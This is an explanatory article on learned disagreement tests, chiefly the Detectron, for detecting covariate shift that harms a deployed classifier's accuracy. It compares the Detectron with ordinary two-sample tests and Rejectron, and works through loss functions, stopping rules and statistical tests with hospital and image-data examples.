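# Learned disagreement tests for harmful covariate shift

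## What is harmful covariate shift, and what do ordinary two-sample tests detect?

A learned disagreement test checks whether a trained classifier remains reliable on new inputs, without needing their correct labels. The operator trains further classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it on the new inputs. If they disagree unusually easily, the test signals harmful covariate shift, a change in the inputs that makes the original classifier less accurate. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposed one such test, the Detectron, as an alternative to ordinary two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

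A hospital might use a classifier to predict which newly admitted patients will die within 14 days. If a patient survives, the correct label arrives two weeks after the prediction, long after staff have acted on it. Meanwhile, the mix of patients may change. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, studied this task using general internal medicine records. A model trained on data from before 2018 hardly dropped in performance when they applied it to each later half-year. But performance fell clearly when they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with a growing share of patients outside that age range. An operator would want an alarm for the change in age but not for the change over time, and would want it before the outcomes are known. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of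 Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, notes that accuracy and similar measures are often impossible to estimate at this stage.

### Shift and harm

The deployed model f was trained on inputs from the training distribution P and now receives inputs from the deployment distribution Q. Each distribution assigns a probability to every possible patient record. Nobody observes P or Q directly. The hospital has a large labelled sample from P and an unlabelled batch of perhaps a few dozen records from Q.

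Covariate shift means that P and Q differ while the rule linking inputs (the covariates) to correct labels stays the same. For example, the hospital might begin to admit more people in their eighties, while an 82-year-old with given readings runs the same risk as before. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with that same record, the rule has changed, which is called concept shift. An unlabelled batch holds no direct evidence of concept shift, since the same patients could arrive whether or not the treatment works.

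Real changes can affect both the inputs and the rule that relates inputs to labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease, but one week in January it predicts pneumonia for 5%. They model this as label shift, in which the frequency of the disease changes but its symptoms stay the same. A cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than when the disease is rare, so the rule from inputs to labels also changes, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

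A shift is harmful if it lowers the accuracy of f and benign if it leaves that accuracy intact. (Ginsberg and colleagues also give a formal definition in terms of disagreement between models, which is a different thing.) For covariate shift a short calculation shows what separates harmful changes from benign ones. Let r(x) be the probability that f is wrong on input x. Since neither f nor the labelling rule has changed, r(x) is the same before and after the shift. The error rate of f is the average of r(x) over whichever inputs arrive, so the shift changes it by

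error on Q − error on P = Σ r(x) · [Q(x) − P(x)],

with the sum running over all possible inputs. Suppose f is wrong for 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the error rate rises from 8% to 12.5%. If f were wrong for 8% of patients in both groups, the same change in the patient mix would cost nothing. Harm depends on whether probability moves towards inputs where r is high, and the size of the movement alone does not settle that.

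A shift in a noise feature is an extreme case. Suppose each record includes the bedside monitor's serial number, which has no bearing on survival and no weight in f. If the hospital replaces every monitor, none of the new serial numbers appear in the training data, so P and Q do not overlap. Yet f makes the same predictions for the same patients and is just as accurate as before.

Trained models also tolerate changes in features that they do use. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the images rotated counterclockwise by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. They then tested it at every fifth degree from −25 to 125. Accuracy was nearly identical at all test angles from −5 to 85, including the untrained angles between the training ones and five degrees beyond them at either end. This narrow margin, from one network on one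 easy task, is little evidence of how much change another model would tolerate, but it does show that a model's competence can extend beyond its training distribution. They call the distributions on which a model still works its generalization set, and concede that characterizing this set precisely is intractable, since it depends on the model, the data and the learning algorithm together.

Small changes can also be harmful. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 images that other researchers later assembled as a new test set for it. The two look very similar, but the classifier that Ginsberg and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 got 87% of the original test images right and only 77% of the new ones.

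### The logic of a two-sample test

A two-sample test looks for evidence against a null hypothesis, here that P = Q. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes four steps. First, the analyst chooses a significance level, often 5%. Second, the analyst computes a test statistic, a single number calculated from the two samples that tends to be large when the distributions differ. Third, the analyst computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. Fourth, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level. The significance level therefore caps the rate of false alarms, which are rejections when P = Q. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when P and Q differ.

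For some statistics, the p-value follows from a formula. For others, the analyst uses a permutation test, pooling the two samples, dividing them again at random, recomputing the statistic, and repeating this many times. If P = Q, it makes no difference which record belongs to which sample, so the recomputed values show how the statistic varies by chance. To reject P = Q at the 5% level, the original value must exceed 95% of them.

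The tests below share this logic and differ in their statistic. Ginsberg and colleagues used all four as points of comparison for the Detectron.

### Black box shift detection

Black box shift detection compares the outputs of f on old and new inputs. Lipton and colleagues designed it for label shift, where it has a clean justification. Write q(ŷ) for the share of new cases to which f assigns label ŷ, q(y) for the true share of label y among them, and p(ŷ | y) for the probability that f outputs ŷ when the truth is y. Under label shift that last quantity stays fixed, so

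q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) · q(y), summing over the labels y.

The predicted class shares change if and only if the true shares do, provided that every label in the new data also occurs in training and the matrix of values p(ŷ | y) is invertible, which roughly means that f can tell the classes apart. An analyst can then test for a change in the label shares without having labels for the new data, by testing for a change in the predictions.

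Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, applied the idea to many other kinds of shift, using the classifier's softmax outputs, which are the probabilities it assigns to each class. For each class, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the old and new values. Its statistic is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the fraction of old values and the fraction of new values below the threshold. Because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, they applied the Bonferroni correction. With K tests at significance level α, they declared a shift only if the smallest p-value fell below α/K, which is 0.5% for ten classes at the 5% level.

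The method needs f, a held-out sample from P and the new batch. It requires no further training and uses the whole batch for the comparison. Because it compares only f's outputs, it does not detect the switch to new bedside monitors, which leaves every output unchanged.

The outputs of f can change substantially with little loss of accuracy. Suppose f correctly flags 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If the share of sick patients doubles from 10% to 20%, the share of patients that f flags rises from 13.5% to 22%, but its accuracy falls only from 94.5% to 94%. Conversely, if new patients receive the same spread of scores as the old ones but f is wrong about them more often, the test won't detect the loss of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues state the underlying proposition that equal input distributions imply equal output distributions, but equal output distributions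 do not in general imply equal input distributions.

### The classifier two-sample test

The classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, rather than using f. Lopez-Paz and Oquab take equal numbers of examples from P and Q, label the old ones 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them, and split the result into a training part and a testing part. They fit a classifier to the training part and measure its accuracy on the testing part. If P = Q, the classifier does no better than chance, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. Accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence that the distributions differ.

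Splitting the data weakens the test when the batch is small. With ten new patients and ten old ones, an even split leaves ten records for training and ten for testing, and the classifier must correctly label at least nine of the ten test records as new or old to detect a shift at the 5% level. With fifty of each, it must label 32 of 50 correctly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that training on more data gives a better classifier but leaves less data for testing, which makes a given accuracy less convincing. Ginsberg and colleagues judged the test technically sound but unsuited to small samples for this reason. In their version, the new classifier started from the architecture and weights of f, which may help it learn, but the statistic does not use the predictions of f.

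### Deep-kernel maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy replaces the classifier with a measure of similarity. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores how alike two inputs are; a common choice falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The squared discrepancy is then

average k within the old set + average k within the new set − 2 × average k between the sets.

If both sets come from one distribution, records resemble the other set's members as much as their own set's, and the total is close to zero. For characteristic kernels, the true discrepancy between P and Q is zero only if P = Q. A fixed kernel works poorly on images because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of what the pictures have in common.

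Feng Liu and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by learning the kernel. In their method, as described in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023), a neural network turns each input into a list of features, and the kernel combines similarity between those features with similarity between the raw inputs. They train the network on one part of the old and new data to make the test as powerful as possible, then run a permutation test on the rest. Like the classifier two-sample test, this test must split the new batch, and it does not use f.

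### H-divergence

H-divergence, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares how well a model can fit the old data, the new data and a mixture of the two. It builds on H-entropy, the lowest average loss that any available action can achieve on a distribution. If the action is to guess a patient's age with a single number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and the H-entropy is the variance. If two populations have mean ages of 40 and 70 and each has a variance of 100, an even mixture of them has a variance of 325, so the best guess for the mixture has more than three times the average squared error of the best guess for either population alone. If the two populations were identical, mixing them would leave the variance unchanged.

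For complex data, Ginsberg and colleagues describe a version that fits three variational autoencoders, one each to the old data, the new data and the mixture. These are neural networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The statistic is the loss on the mixture minus the smaller of the other two losses, and the threshold comes from repeated runs on data without a shift. Like the Detectron, the method trains on the new batch without setting any of it aside. In principle the analyst could choose a loss that reflects the decisions at stake, but an autoencoder's loss measures reconstruction error, which a change in how images look can raise whether or not the change makes f less accurate.

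| Test | What it compares | Role of f | Use of the new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | Distributions of the softmax outputs | Supplies the outputs | No training, no split |
| Classifier two-sample test | Accuracy at telling old from new, against 50% | None required | Trains on one part, tests on the rest |
| Deep-kernel maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity within and between the two sets | None | Learns the kernel on one part, tests on the rest |
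| H-divergence with autoencoders | Loss on the mixture against loss on each set | None | Trains on all of it, no split |

### Why more data does not help

A test of P = Q is consistent if, whenever P and Q differ, its power approaches 100% as the samples grow. This is usually desirable, but for the hospital it means that, given enough patients, the test will flag any change, even new serial numbers on the monitors.

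Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula that shows how this happens. Suppose the classifier can tell old from new with accuracy ½ + ε on unseen cases, and n cases remain for testing. The power at significance level α is then approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its 1 − α quantile, about 1.645 for a 5% level. With an accuracy of 55%, the formula gives a power of 26% for 100 test cases, 94% for 1,000 and 99.8% for 2,000. Even a classifier that is right only 51% of the time yields 99% power with 40,000 cases. Any fixed ε above zero leads to near-certain detection eventually, and nothing in the formula refers to the accuracy of f.

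Two-sample tests also flag harmless shifts at ordinary sample sizes. Ginsberg blacked out a five-by-five-pixel square in each corner of the MNIST images. A simple classifier got 98.5% of the original images right and 98.1% of the altered ones. With ten images from each set, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on mean image brightness alone detected the change in 98% of runs. He gives this figure at a significance level of zero, which can't be established with a finite number of runs, but the two sets are evidently easy to separate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects viewed from 0 to 175 degrees and evaluated it on views from 180 to 355 degrees. Their tests found a clear shift, but the classifier lost no accuracy.

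They also found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which most users treat as random samples from one collection. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open. When they compared the two groups of sixes pixel by pixel, the smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Their check for harm found no evidence that this shift was harmful.

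These alarms are statistically correct, because P and Q did differ and the significance level limits alarms only when P = Q. They are still false alarms to an operator who must decide whether to withdraw a model. The same problem can arise in practice, since populations of real patients are rarely identical from one season to the next. A stricter significance level would not solve it, because it suppresses the weakest evidence of change first. The test would miss a subtle shift like CIFAR-10.1, which lowers accuracy by ten points, before it stopped flagging the blacked-out corners.

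Rabanser and colleagues proposed distinguishing harmful shifts from benign ones by obtaining correct labels for the inputs that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then measuring f's accuracy on them. They found that this takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than measuring accuracy on the whole sample. The method is practical when an expert can label an image on request, but no expert can supply the label for 14-day mortality until the 14 days are over.

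Black box shift detection avoids some alarms about harmless shifts because it tests only f's outputs. But those outputs don't show where f is likely to be wrong, which is the r(x) in the calculation above. Only labels reveal r(x) directly. The operator does have f, the labelled data it was trained on and the learning algorithm. Can a test use these to detect the changes that harm f's performance and ignore the rest?

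## How is a classifier trained to agree on old data and disagree on new data?

Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate on a hospital's past patients but contradict each other about many of the patients admitted this week. If survival and death are the only possible predictions, one classifier is wrong every time they differ. We can't tell which one from the past records, because both classifiers fit them. In a learned disagreement test, the operator searches for a second classifier that differs from the deployed model f in this way. If the search succeeds, the training data do not determine the right answers for the new patients, and f's answers depend partly on arbitrary details of its training.

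### Rejectron

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron, which decides when a classifier should abstain on new inputs. It was designed to give guarantees that hold even if an adversary chooses those inputs. Rejectron lets the classifier abstain because a spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send thousands of copies and push the error rate of a classifier that must always answer close to 100%. It also uses the unlabelled new inputs, because a thousand near-copies of one image look suspicious only as a group.

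One of their examples is a rule that holds on an interval, such as a drug that works only between two unknown doses. In the training data, doses from 20 to 30 mg worked, while doses up to 10 mg and doses from 45 to 50 mg did not. The classifier f has to place its boundaries somewhere in the gaps, and it predicts that the drug works from 15 to 37 mg. Suppose there are 100 new cases, 60 at 33 mg and 40 at 40 mg. An interval that ends at 31 mg fits the training data just as well and disagrees with f on the 60 cases at 33 mg. An interval that ends at 42 mg also fits and disagrees with f on the other 40. No single interval can disagree with f on all 100, because the drug would have to fail at 33 mg and work again at 40 mg. But each case is disputed by one of the two intervals, so Rejectron would reject the whole batch.

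If the new doses all lay between 60 and 80 mg, a two-sample test would flag them. Rejectron would accept them all, because every interval that fits the training data gives the same answer as f at those doses.

The algorithm takes n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled new inputs and a tolerance ε. It fits f to the training data and then repeats three steps:

1. Among all classifiers in the same function class as f, find the g with the highest score, where score = (share of the new inputs that g newly contradicts) − (n + 1) × (share of the training inputs that g contradicts).
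2. If the score is ε or less, stop.
3. Otherwise, reject every input on which g contradicts f, and return to step 1.

A single disagreement with f on the training data lowers g's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1, while disagreements on the new data can raise it by at most 1 in total. The best g therefore agrees with f on every training input. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

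An ordinary learning algorithm can carry out the search in step 1. The analyst gives it n + 1 copies of each training input with f's label, and one copy of each new input not yet rejected, with the opposite label. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on this artificial data set also has the highest score.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their goal PQ learning. A method achieves it if, given enough data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any P and Q and any true rule in the function class:

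rejection rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε.

The error rate counts only inputs that the method accepts, so without the first term, a method could succeed by rejecting everything. No method could guarantee few rejections on Q, since a whole batch may fall into a gap, as the doses did. The rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of inputs.

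For Rejectron, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension of the function class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on nine features, d is 10. With 10,000 training inputs and δ = 5%, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate on Q is at most 57%, which is too high to be useful. With a million training inputs, the error rate on Q is at most 7%, and at most 3.4% of inputs from P are rejected. They also proved that for some function classes the sum of the error and rejection rates must be at least of the order of √(d/n), so no algorithm could do much better in general.

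In the proof, disagreement limits error because the true rule is itself a candidate for g. By assumption, it belongs to the function class and fits the training data. If f were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs still accepted, the true rule would score above ε and the loop could not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training input. If a few simple classifiers define the rejected region and it contains none of n inputs from P, it will rarely contain a new input from P.

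A successful rival must exist where f is often wrong, but one may also exist where f is right, so finding one doesn't show that f is wrong. In the example, f may well be right that the drug works at 33 mg.

Ginsberg and colleagues built the Detectron on this search, after listing several obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. Rejectron handles only two classes, because flipping a label makes sense only if there is one alternative. It also assumes that some classifier in the model class fits the training labels without error, and that the learner always finds the classifier with the fewest errors. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed noisy data too, but if even the best classifier has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is around 10% for η = 1%.

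Repeating the training data is another obstacle, since each round needs about n² examples for a training set of size n. Ginsberg and colleagues used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from several hospitals, with 302,436 training images. At that size, each round would need about 91 billion examples.

They considered overfitting the most serious problem. Rejectron's guarantee holds only if the function class is simple relative to the amount of data. A large neural network can memorise a small batch and disagree with f on every case in it, even if the batch comes from P. Nothing in Rejectron's loop prevents this.

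### Constrained disagreement classifiers

The Detectron replaces the perfect search with brief, ordinary training. Ginsberg and colleagues define a constrained disagreement classifier g by three properties. It belongs to the same function class as f and learns from the training data by the same algorithm. It performs about as well as f on unseen inputs from P. It disagrees with f on as much of the new batch as possible while meeting the first two conditions.

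For a neural network, training starts from a copy of f, so at first g makes the same predictions as f everywhere. The operator records f's predicted label for each new input, mixes the new inputs with the labelled training data, and continues training with one loss for each kind of case. On training cases, g keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log g_y(x), where g_y(x) is the probability that g assigns to the correct label y. This uses the true labels, so where f misclassified a training case, g has an incentive to correct it. On new cases, g has the disagreement cross-entropy. With K classes, this is

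−(1/(K − 1)) · Σ log g_c(x), summing over every class c except the one that f predicts.

It is the average of the ordinary losses that g would incur if each of the other classes in turn were the correct label. With two classes there is only one other label, and the formula reduces to flipping f's prediction. If f predicts that a patient will survive, the loss is −log of the probability that g gives to death. The full loss is

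[Σ ordinary loss over the training data + λ · Σ disagreement cross-entropy over the new batch] / (total number of cases),

where λ sets the weight of a new case relative to a training case.

The disagreement cross-entropy cannot fall below log(K − 1), which it reaches when g gives f's label zero probability and the other classes equal probability. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would be a simpler way to discourage f's label, but Ginsberg points out that this loss has no minimum. It falls without limit as the probability of f's label approaches zero, so training could lower the total indefinitely by driving down that probability on a single case.

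Random forests and some other models do not learn by following the gradient of a loss. For these, Ginsberg and colleagues copy each new case K − 1 times, give each copy a different one of the labels f did not predict, and weight each copy by 1/(K − 1). With five classes, one new case becomes four training examples, each with a quarter of the weight. If the model minimises cross-entropy, the weighted sum of the copies' losses equals the disagreement cross-entropy. The factor λ still multiplies these weights. With two classes, each new case has one copy with the opposite label.

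They recommend training g with any regularisation and data augmentation used to train f, such as random cropping of images, so that g generalises in the same way as f. If f learned to tolerate a small change in framing because its training images were cropped at random, a g trained without cropping could disagree with f because of that change alone.

### The weight on new cases

Rejectron protects the training data by repeating them. The Detectron achieves a similar priority by giving the new cases less weight. Ginsberg and colleagues justify their choice of λ with a counting argument. Suppose g earns 1 point for each training case on which it agrees with the label and λ points for each new case on which it contradicts f. If the batch contains |Q| cases, contradicting all of them earns λ|Q| points. For a single training case to be worth more than the entire batch, λ|Q| must be below 1. They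 therefore set

λ = 1/(|Q| + 1).

For a batch of 50, λ is 1/51, or about 0.02. Contradicting f on all 50 new cases adds only 50/51 of a point, or about 0.98, so giving up even one training case to do it lowers the total score. Each case appears once, so 50,000 training cases and 50 new ones make 50,050 examples instead of billions. Ginsberg and colleagues report that this value of λ needed no tuning.

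Neural networks learn from groups of a few hundred cases at a time, and a small batch of ten new patients would be absent from most of these groups. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest putting the whole new batch into every group and filling the remaining places with training cases. Each new case then appears many times during one pass through the training data, so they divide λ by the number of groups in a pass.

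The counting argument treats each answer as simply right or wrong, but g minimises cross-entropy, so the priority given to training data can fail. Suppose g initially gives each of 50 new patients a 99% chance of survival, in agreement with f, and training changes each prediction to a 51% chance of death. The disagreement loss falls from 4.61 to 0.67 per patient, which lowers the total loss by 3.85 after summing over the batch and weighting by 1/51. When the probability g gives to a training patient's correct label falls from 99% to 49%, the loss rises by only 0.70. So g could misclassify five training patients this way, contradict f on the whole batch, and still have a lower total loss.

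A flexible network may be able to fit every training label and also memorise the opposite of f's answer for each new case. It would then satisfy the counting argument, but its disagreement would carry no information about the shift, so the operator has to limit the training in some other way.

### When to stop, and when to train another

Ginsberg and colleagues use accuracy on held-out data for this purpose. Before training g, they measure f's accuracy on a labelled validation set from P, which neither f nor g learns from directly. After each pass through the data, they measure g's accuracy on the same set and stop if it is more than 5 percentage points below f's. They also stop after ten passes at most. Their code's documentation likewise describes a limited compute budget as a guard against overfitting.

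If the new batch comes from P, no pattern distinguishes it from the old data, so g can disagree with f only by learning exceptions for individual cases. Those exceptions should make its predictions worse for similar patients in the validation set. If the batch comes from a different distribution, g can learn a general rule that changes its predictions on the batch but not on the validation set.

The validation check is a weaker safeguard than this suggests, because a large network may memorise ten exceptions with hardly any loss of accuracy elsewhere. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained g for too long in an experiment with batches of 100 images, it eventually contradicted f on nearly every image, both from CIFAR-10 and from the shifted CIFAR-10.1. The final disagreement rate therefore couldn't distinguish the two, but the rate rose much faster on CIFAR-10.1. As a rule of thumb, they fix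 the amount of training so that g contradicts f on about half of an unshifted batch, which leaves room for more disagreement on a shifted one. The right amount depends on the data and the model, and neither it nor the 5-point tolerance follows from theory.

A single g rarely finds every possible contradiction. In the drug example, one interval contradicted f at 33 mg and another at 40 mg, but none did both. The Detectron therefore trains a sequence of classifiers, as Rejectron does. Suppose the first contradicts f on 12 of 50 new patients. The operator removes those 12, starts again from f, and trains a second classifier to contradict f on the remaining 38. If the second contradicts f on 5 of those, the third is trained on the remaining 33. Ginsberg and colleagues trained up to five classifiers in their main tests. The disagreement rate is the share of the original batch on which at least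 one of these classifiers contradicts f. After two rounds in this example, it is 17 out of 50, or 34%.

To check whether the procedure produces classifiers that fit their definition, the researchers ran it 100 times on batches of 50 images, with up to ten classifiers in each sequence. At every sequence length, the disagreement rate was higher on CIFAR-10.1 than on unseen CIFAR-10 images, and the classifiers kept their accuracy on CIFAR-10. As the sequence grew, f became more accurate on the images where no classifier in the sequence had yet disagreed with it. The early disagreements were thus disproportionately on images that f had misclassified, as expected if the search resembles Rejectron's.

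### A flaw with three or more classes

With more than two classes, the disagreement cross-entropy can be higher when g disagrees with f than when it agrees. Suppose there are three classes and f predicts class 3. If g assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it agrees with f, and its loss is 1.61. If g assigns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it confidently disagrees with f, but its loss is 2.31. The loss is higher because it averages the negative log probabilities of classes 1 and 2, and class 2 has almost no probability. The minimum loss is 0.69, when g assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

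Ginsberg and colleagues intended g to spread its probabilities, and one version of their test measures that spread. They also proved that the best contradicting prediction always has a lower loss than any agreeing one. With three classes, an agreeing prediction has a loss of at least log 3 (about 1.10), while the best contradicting prediction has a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). But the proof compares only the lowest losses possible for each kind of prediction. During training, g must also fit the old data, and a compromise between the two losses can leave it agreeing where contradiction would be better.

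Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, analysed this compromise. The quantity that g should maximise is

α × (rate at which g contradicts f on Q) − (rate at which g is wrong on P),

which they call the disagreement discrepancy. In the Detectron, α is about 1/n for n training cases. Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg had used a similar critic in 2023 to bound a model's error on unlabelled data. Neither method can maximise these rates directly, because a rate changes in jumps and gives gradient training nothing to follow, so both use a smooth loss instead. Such a loss is Bayes consistent if, given unlimited data and a free choice of functions, minimising it also maximises the quantity of interest. Marchant and colleagues proved that the losses in both methods fail this condition whenever there are more than two classes.

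A single input x that f classifies correctly shows the failure. Let w = P(x)/(αQ(x)) be the weight of the old data at x relative to the new. To maximise the discrepancy, g should agree with f if w is above 1 and disagree if w is below 1. Under the Detectron's loss, g's best probabilities are proportional to w for f's class and to 1/(K − 1) for each other class, so g predicts f's class whenever w exceeds 1/(K − 1). With five classes and w = 0.5, f's class gets a probability of 1/3 and the other four get 1/6 each. The other classes are together twice as likely as f's class, but each is less likely on its own, so g agrees with f when it should disagree.

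The same happens for any w between 1/(K − 1) and 1. This range is empty with two classes, runs from 0.25 to 1 with five, and runs from 0.11 to 1 with ten. As a result, g disagrees with f too rarely. With 358 training records, g should disagree with f on any kind of patient that is more than 358 times as common in Q as in P. With five classes, the disagreement cross-entropy raises that threshold to 1,432 times.

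Marchant and colleagues propose replacing it with

−log(1 − g_f(x)),

where g_f(x) is the probability that g assigns to f's predicted class. This loss depends only on how much probability g leaves for the other classes together, and how g divides it among them makes no difference. With two classes, 1 − g_f(x) is simply the probability of the other class, so the two losses are identical. With three, they rank the earlier predictions differently:

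| g's probabilities for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Does g contradict f? | Disagreement cross-entropy | Replacement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | No | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Yes | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Yes | 0.69 | 0 |

Marchant and colleagues state that their loss is Bayes consistent for any number of classes. But in their proof they assume that g agrees with f only if it gives f's class a probability above one half, which is true only for two classes. With three classes and w = 0.79, minimizing the combined loss sets the probability of f's class to w/(1 + w), or 0.44, but does not determine how the other two classes share the rest. If f's class is listed last, the prediction (0.56, 0, 0.44) disagrees with f, as it should, but (0.28, 0.28, 0.44) has the same loss and agrees with f. The second prediction is the only minimum under the old loss. The new loss therefore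 also has minima that disagree with f, but it does not guarantee that training will find one of them.

Even a sound consistency proof would concern unlimited data and unrestricted functions, so it could not show how much the choice of loss matters for a batch of ten patients. Marchant and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of that. In one, they trained linear critics on the outputs of image classifiers, using eight data sets, each with more than two classes. Their loss achieved a higher discrepancy than both older losses in 87.5% of cases before they introduced any deliberate attacks on the data.

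Marchant and colleagues also ran the Detectron itself on the UCI Heart Disease data, which contain patient records from several countries. Ginsberg and colleagues had trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and treated those from Switzerland and Long Beach as the shifted population. They had reduced the diagnosis to two classes, disease or no disease, and with two classes the choice of loss makes no difference. Marchant and colleagues restored the original five levels of severity. They trained the critics with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on batches of 10, 20 and 50 patients, and repeated each experiment 500 times.

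The results were measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted batch gives a stronger sign of shift than a randomly chosen unshifted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Patients in the batch | Disagreement cross-entropy | Replacement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

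The 95% confidence intervals for the two losses do not overlap at any batch size. The gain is substantial for batches of 10 and 20 patients, but at 50 the old loss was already close to perfect. These figures summarise performance over all significance levels, so they do not give the power at the 5% level. They also come from one data set and one kind of model. XGBoost scales each step by an estimate of the loss's curvature, and Marchant and colleagues used a different estimate for each loss, which may explain part of the difference.

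On this evidence, the replacement is still the better choice for an operator whose classifier has more than two classes, and it requires changing only one line of the loss. It makes no difference to the hospital's prediction of 14-day mortality, which has only two classes. Of the three data sets in Ginsberg and colleagues' main experiments, only CIFAR-10 has more than two classes, so the flaw could have reduced the Detectron's power only there.

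## How does the disagreement rate become a hypothesis test?

To interpret a disagreement rate, an operator has to know what rate the same procedure produces when P = Q. Suppose the classifiers that the operator trains against f contradict it on 24 of 50 new cases. Ginsberg plotted the results of many runs on batches of 50 images, with five classifiers in each sequence. The classifiers contradicted f on roughly 12 to 26 unseen images from CIFAR-10, where nothing had shifted, and on roughly 20 to 35 images from CIFAR-10.1, so a result of 24 could come from either dataset. With longer training, memorisation would push both ranges towards 50.

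### Splitting the batch

One solution is to measure disagreement on cases that g has never seen. The operator divides the new batch in two, trains g to contradict f on one half, and counts contradictions separately on the other half and on unseen cases from P. If P = Q, g is equally likely to contradict f on a case from either group, and an exact test such as Fisher's can compare the two counts.

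With a batch of ten patients, five remain for measurement. Suppose g contradicts f on four of them and on none of five unseen old patients. If P = Q, the four contradictions were equally likely to fall on any four of these ten measured patients. There are 210 ways to choose four patients from ten, and only 5 of them put all four in the new group, so the p-value is 5/210, or 2.4%. Three contradictions against none would give 8.3%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

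This comparison is valid no matter how the operator trained g. If g has only memorised exceptions for the five training patients, those exceptions won't make it disagree with f more often on the other five than on old patients.

Ginsberg and colleagues support the idea with a theorem, their Theorem 1. Take a classifier g that agrees with f on the training data and contradicts it on a batch of new inputs. Draw n further inputs from P and n from Q, and count how many times g contradicts f in each group. If the count from Q is the larger one with probability greater than

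p* = ½ · (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ),

then P and Q must differ. Here C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 it is 184,756, and 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576, so p* is about 0.412.

The bound comes from the chance of a tie. If P = Q, both counts follow the same binomial distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger. The probability that the count from Q is larger is therefore half the probability that the counts differ. Ties are rarest when g contradicts f on half of all inputs. For n = 10, they then occur 17.6% of the time, so without a shift, no g can make the count from Q larger with probability above 41.2%. Ties become rarer as n grows, and the bound rises towards 50%, reaching 46.0% for n = 50.

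An operator can't apply this theorem to a single batch, because it concerns how often the count from Q would be larger over many repeated draws, and one batch gives only one comparison. Raising an alarm whenever the new count was larger could give a false-alarm rate of up to 41%. If the true probability of a larger count were 0.6, the operator would need about 40 fresh batches of ten to distinguish it from 0.412 with 80% power at the 5% level. An operator with 400 unseen new cases would do better to pool them in one exact test.

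The derivation also doesn't use how the operator trained g, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that training g to disagree will produce a powerful test. The theorem does show that extra disagreement on unseen inputs is evidence of a shift, and so motivates the Detectron.

Ginsberg also describes a Bayesian version based on observed counts, illustrated with 20 unseen cases from Q and 10,000 from P. If both disagreement rates have uniform priors, then 4 disagreements in 20 cases from Q and 1,000 in 10,000 from P give a probability of about 95% that the rate is higher on Q. This is not the probability that a shift has occurred, because uniform priors assign zero probability to the two rates being equal. The 20 cases must also be ones that g did not train on, so the batch must again be split.

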